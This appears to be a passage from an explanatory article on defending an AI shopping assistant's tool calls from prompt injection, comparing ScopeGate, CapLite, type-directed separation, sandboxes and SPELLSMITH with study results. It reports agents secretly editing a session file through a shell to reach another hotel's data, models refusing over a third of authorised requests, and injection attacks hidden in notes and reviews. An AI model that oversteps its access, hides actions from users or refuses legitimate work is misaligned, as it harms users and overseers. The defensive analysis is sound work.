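Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and the tools and denies any call its rules don't cover. An operator lists the permitted tools, the permitted values for sensitive arguments such as payout accounts, and the largest permitted payment. An early version let NaN ("not a number") past the payment limit, because NaN isn't greater than any number. The corrected version requires a finite number between zero and the limit. It denied all 48 attacks in a fixed set, and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that could read the reason for each refusal and try again.

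A fixed list of approved values works well for a merchant with one payout account, but it wouldn't work for the shop's order numbers. The valid order numbers differ for each customer, so the handler has to look up who owns the order.

### Keeping identity out of the arguments

A developer might instead let the model supply a customer number and have the server check it. Baig and colleagues tested a similar design with a tool that took a hotel's identifier as an argument and returned its reservations. The user was authorised to access three hotels and was working on one of them. The server correctly checked that the requested hotel was among the three.

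In 41 trials the user gave an ordinary business reason for wanting another hotel's figures. The models requested them 26 times, and the server supplied them each time. That isn't obviously a failure, because the user asked for the data and was entitled to it. But a stranger's text can prompt the same request. In another 132 trials the researchers added hostile instructions, disguised as a system directive or hidden in a guest's note, and the tool returned another hotel's data in 46 of them.

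The researchers then removed the identifier from the schema and took the hotel from the session data. The server never accepted a call that named another hotel. But in 12 of the 56 trials with the business request, the agent used a command shell to switch its session to another hotel without telling the user. It could do this because the session data was an editable plain text file. A signed token prevents this because any change to it breaks the signature, and the researchers' production server rejected tokens altered in this way.

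The shop's three-field schema already has no place for a customer's identity, so planted text can't make the model claim to be someone else.

### Why the model shouldn't decide

The shop could give the model a list of the customer's permissions and tell it to refuse everything else. In *SudoBench*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading models on this job with 135 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair had the same request and documents but differed in one fact, such as whether the company had verified a memo's author. The model had to act in one case and refuse in the other.

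Without information about permissions, the models carried out both tasks in 55% of pairs. With the user's permissions and a label showing who wrote each document, they got both tasks right in 49% of pairs. That is a large improvement, but the models are still far too unreliable to protect money.

A perfect check outside the model would have raised the figure only to 63%, because the models failed to complete 37% of the requests they were supposed to carry out. When they gave a reason, it was most often that the data was sensitive. The tests date from April and May 2026, so the newest models may do better. The shop should still test whether customers receive the refunds they are owed, as well as whether thieves are refused, because a server that blocks bad calls can't supply the valid ones an overcautious model never makes.

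### Narrow credentials

The code for the ownership check may contain mistakes, so the plugin's own permissions should be limited too. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) defines the principle of least privilege as giving a program only the privileges essential to its task. The shop's lookup function can use a restricted database account, and its refund function can use a payment key that issues refunds but can't transfer money anywhere else.

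According to *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), plugins in some popular agents, such as OpenClaw, receive all of the agent's permissions when they load. A plugin that needs to read only one configuration file can therefore read every file the agent can reach.

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) proposes splitting an agent into two parts, each with its own access token. The part that handles trusted data gets the user's normal permissions, while the part that reads untrusted data gets access to only a minimal set of tools and resources. A planted product review could then influence only the part of the shop's assistant that can't see orders.

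OWASP's 2023 entry also says a plugin's key should identify requests that arrive through the plugin. The payment service could then set a lower refund limit for the assistant than for an employee.

Narrow credentials limit the damage from a mistake but don't replace the ownership check, because a key that only allows refunds can still be used to refund another customer's order.

### Confirmation with the real values

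MCP recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and that applications show the arguments before sending them. Ms O'Brien can notice a wrong order or amount if the confirmation message reads "Refund 12.00 dollars for the blue lamp in order 4417", but not if it only reads "Issue the refund?" Ordinary code should build this message from the call's arguments and the shop's records, because a model under prompt injection could write a misleading summary.

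The call that runs must also be the call she approved. *L3M* (2026) describes a system for running agents in which each approval specifies the exact bytes that will run. The shop could do something similar by storing the arguments when it displays them and running the call with those arguments when she clicks. If the model sent a new call after the click, planted text could change the amount.

This step should happen on the shop's own website, where the customer is logged in. Otherwise, a script that calls the plugin directly could claim that she had agreed.

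Confirmation protects Ms O'Brien from an assistant that somebody else has manipulated, but it doesn't protect the shop from a dishonest customer who approves a refund she isn't owed. The shop's rules or an employee have to catch that. People who see too many confirmation prompts also tend to stop reading them, so the shop should require confirmation for refunds and address changes but not for lookups.

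### Asking where a value came from

Suppose Ms O'Brien has two recent orders and asks for a refund on one of them, but a review planted by a stranger causes the model to refund the other. She owns both, so the ownership check passes even though the order number came from the review and not from her.

Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, deal with this by comparing each call with what the user wrote. Their defence, CapLite, sorts the parameters of every tool that changes something into four roles:

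| Role | Examples | Where the value may come from |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Recipient, account, amount, order number, web address | The user's request, or a value the user confirms |
| Free text | Body or subject of a message | Anywhere |
| Time | Date of a meeting or payment | Anywhere |
| Control | Yes-or-no setting, item from a fixed list | The model's original plan or the user's request |

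Fixed rules assign these roles from the tool's schema, so planted text can't influence them. A parameter counts as authority unless the schema marks it as one of the others. CapLite then works through a request in five steps:

1. The model plans the task from the user's request and the tool descriptions, before it sees any tool results. It commits to a list of calls that change something, leaving placeholders for values it has to look up. Nothing later can add to this list or reorder it.
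2. The model looks up information with read-only tools, and can adapt its lookups to what it finds.
3. Ordinary code extracts possible values for each placeholder from the results. For an authority parameter, it keeps only those that the user's request also contains. The model picks one of them and can't write its own.
4. The model writes any free text, such as the body of an email.
5. Before each change, ordinary code checks that every authority value exactly matches one in the request. If a value is missing, CapLite asks the user.

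The planted order number would fail this check, because Ms O'Brien never typed it.

Xu and colleagues tested CapLite on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, chat, banking and travel tasks. They used 15 openly available models, most of them small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Four rival defences rely on something that the agent's own model writes, such as a policy or a program:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 |
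|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 435 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 214 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 |

The finding that no attacks succeeded is convincing because it follows from the design. 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded when the researchers removed the final check, and 53 succeeded when they let the model add changes after reading tool results.

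Under this design, the agents completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks. In 43% of the failures, the plan left out a change that the task needed. Requests for confirmation caused about a tenth of the failures, and a real user could have answered some of those requests. Small models plan badly, but even the largest model tested dropped from completing 77.9% of tasks under attack to 46.2%. *Twin Agent* (2026) argues more generally that designs that plan first are less suited to long jobs such as software development, because the agent has to keep inspecting results and revising its approach.

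An exact match can also be too strict. A customer who asks for "12 dollars" never writes 1,200, the amount in cents, so the shop would probably have to let its tool accept dollars.

CapLite leaves several things open to planted text, including the wording of an email, the date of a payment, which information the agent looks up, and the answer the user finally reads. It also trusts the user completely. If a thief typed the neighbour's order number, CapLite would let it through because it was in the user's request, and only the ownership check would stop the refund.

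### Restricting what untrusted text can pass on

The order plugin's schema limits what the model can send to a tool. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses types to limit what can reach the model from text written by strangers.

In their design, a quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't take actions. A privileged model takes the actions but receives only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and items from fixed lists, none of which can hold a planted instruction. An earlier design, which Willison proposed in 2023, hides all of the quarantined model's output from the privileged model. That is safer still, but it rules out any task in which the decision depends on what the text says.

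In their shopping agent, for example, the quarantined model turns each product review into two numbers from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged model sees the median scores and the number of reviews. The researchers built three agents, each with and without this protection:

| Agent | Tasks completed without protection | Tasks completed with protection | Successful attacks without protection | Successful attacks with protection |
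|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Arranging meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The protection did not reduce performance when a few numbers or time slots contained everything the agent needed. Much more information is lost with a bug report, because the privileged model receives the type of bug and which lines of code look suspicious, but not the user's description of what went wrong.

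Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that the method stops instructions but not lies. Fake reviews can still raise a product's score. Even if the shop's quarantined model reduced a complaint to "delivered" or "not delivered", a dishonest customer could still claim the parcel never came. The researchers also cap the length of lists, because a long enough list of numbers could spell out a sentence.

### Messages, searches and code

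Some fields, such as the body of an email, need free text because no schema can describe every acceptable message. The shop can still control almost everything else about the email. The handler can take the recipient's address from the customer's account, limit the body's length, and send it as plain text so that an attacker can't hide a link behind other words.

Planted text might still put a false statement in an email from the shop, or another customer's details if the model has seen them. The model that writes the email should therefore read only what the recipient is allowed to see.

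Searches are easier to protect. The handler can pass the text to the database as a value, as it did with Ms O'Brien's name, and return only results that the caller is allowed to see. A search on an outside website is riskier, because the query sends any private information that the model included outside the shop.

Fields that accept program code or shell commands are the hardest to secure, because the free text is itself a set of instructions. For fields that must stay open, OWASP advised developers in 2023 to inspect the text for harmful operations. Filters that search shell commands for forbidden text have proved unreliable, as SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports. Developers can instead replace the shell with narrow tools, or keep it and restrict what it can reach.

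### Narrow tools or a general tool in a sandbox

OWASP and NVIDIA both favour narrow tools. A narrow tool is easier to test, and it gives the server a specific action to authorise. A refund call contains an order number, which the handler can check against the customer's identity. A script that issues the same refund might be 50 lines long, and it would be very hard to determine in advance whose money it will move.

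The case for general tools is that developers can't predict every step of some jobs. Jacob and colleagues based their bug-fixing agent on mini-swe-agent, a design whose only action is to run a shell command. The agent uses the shell to read, search and edit files and to run tests, which the researchers say gives it "significant flexibility". To replace the shell, a developer would need a tool for every way that projects build and test their code.

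The 68.3% success rate shows that a single general tool can work well, but it isn't evidence that narrow tools would do worse, because the protected agent used the same shell and differed only in what it could read. Xu and colleagues offer a more direct comparison between CaMeL, which has the model write a program and then runs it under strict controls, and CapLite, which uses fixed plans. On two Gemma models that wrote such programs reliably, CaMeL completed 12 to 14 percentage points more tasks under attack than CapLite. A program can repeat a step for every record and choose the next step based on what it finds.

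Supporters of general tools rely on a sandbox to contain the damage. *L3M* describes one that splits the job of building software between separate agents:

- **Fetching.** One stage downloads the outside code that the project needs. It sees only public lists of that code, so it has no secrets to leak.
- **Building.** Another agent builds the program without network access, and can't run the result.
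- **Running.** A different agent runs the program, also without network access. It can't change the program, and can write only to a new, empty folder.

Hostile code might still spoil the output, but it would have no network connection to send anything out. *L3M* offers this as an optional pattern for developers.

A sandbox limits what code can reach, but doesn't check whether an action within those limits is authorised. If the shop put its payment key inside the sandbox, any code there could refund any order. A general tool can also let an agent get around the limits of a narrow one. The agents that switched hotels in Baig and colleagues' test couldn't do so through the reservation tool, so they used the shell.

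The choice depends mainly on whether a developer can list the tasks in advance. The shop's assistant handles three tasks and doesn't need a shell. A coding agent probably needs one, but its sandbox can hold a copy of the project and no passwords. If the code has to do something outside the sandbox, such as publish a new version, it can call a narrow tool that checks who is making the request.

### Warnings in tool descriptions

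A company that installs someone else's tool server may be unable to change the handler. Shi and colleagues designed their method, SPELLSMITH, for this situation. It first estimates from a tool's name, description and schema which parameters could carry hostile text and what kind of flaw they might trigger. It then adds a security warning to the description, with rules about which requests to refuse. Finally, it asks the model to reconsider each call before making it, based on what the user wants and whether the arguments look dangerous.

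The researchers wrote 792 malicious prompts based on the disclosed vulnerabilities they had collected, and tried them on GPT-4o. This table shows the share of attempts that succeeded:

| Warning in the tool description | Without reconsidering | With reconsidering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning about this type of flaw | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
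| Warning about the flaw SPELLSMITH identified | 6.69% | 0.04% |

The full method reduced the share of successful attempts from 56.61% to 0.04%. These percentages are consistent with three attempts per prompt, in which case 0.04% would be one success in 2,376 attempts.

Most of the improvement came from asking the model to reconsider, which cut the rate to 2.19% even without a warning. Even a warning about the wrong flaw worked much better than none, which suggests that warnings work partly by making the model more suspicious in general.

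A more suspicious model may also refuse legitimate calls, and Shi and colleagues report no test of this. All 792 prompts were malicious, so a model that refused every request would have scored 0%, the best possible result. The concern is realistic because the models in *SudoBench* failed more than a third of authorised requests. Before using SPELLSMITH, a company should test it on a large sample of its ordinary requests and count how many still work.

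The test also used only one model, which is now old. Newer models might resist more of these prompts without help, or might respond to the warnings differently. The set of prompts was fixed, whereas a real attacker can rewrite a prompt after each refusal. None of this protects a server from someone who calls it directly.

Shi and colleagues argue that SPELLSMITH is about as effective as repairing the code and takes much less work. They have a point about the work, since the repairs they studied were often large and slow, and some failed. But their experiments compare different warnings with one another and don't test SPELLSMITH against repaired servers. A sound repair, such as passing arguments as a list instead of through a shell, stops the attack no matter which model makes the call, and even if no model is involved.

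The shop controls its own handler and should repair it. A company waiting for someone else to repair a handler can use SPELLSMITH in the meantime. The company should also block direct connections to the server and run the server in a sandbox, because those measures still work when the model makes a mistake.
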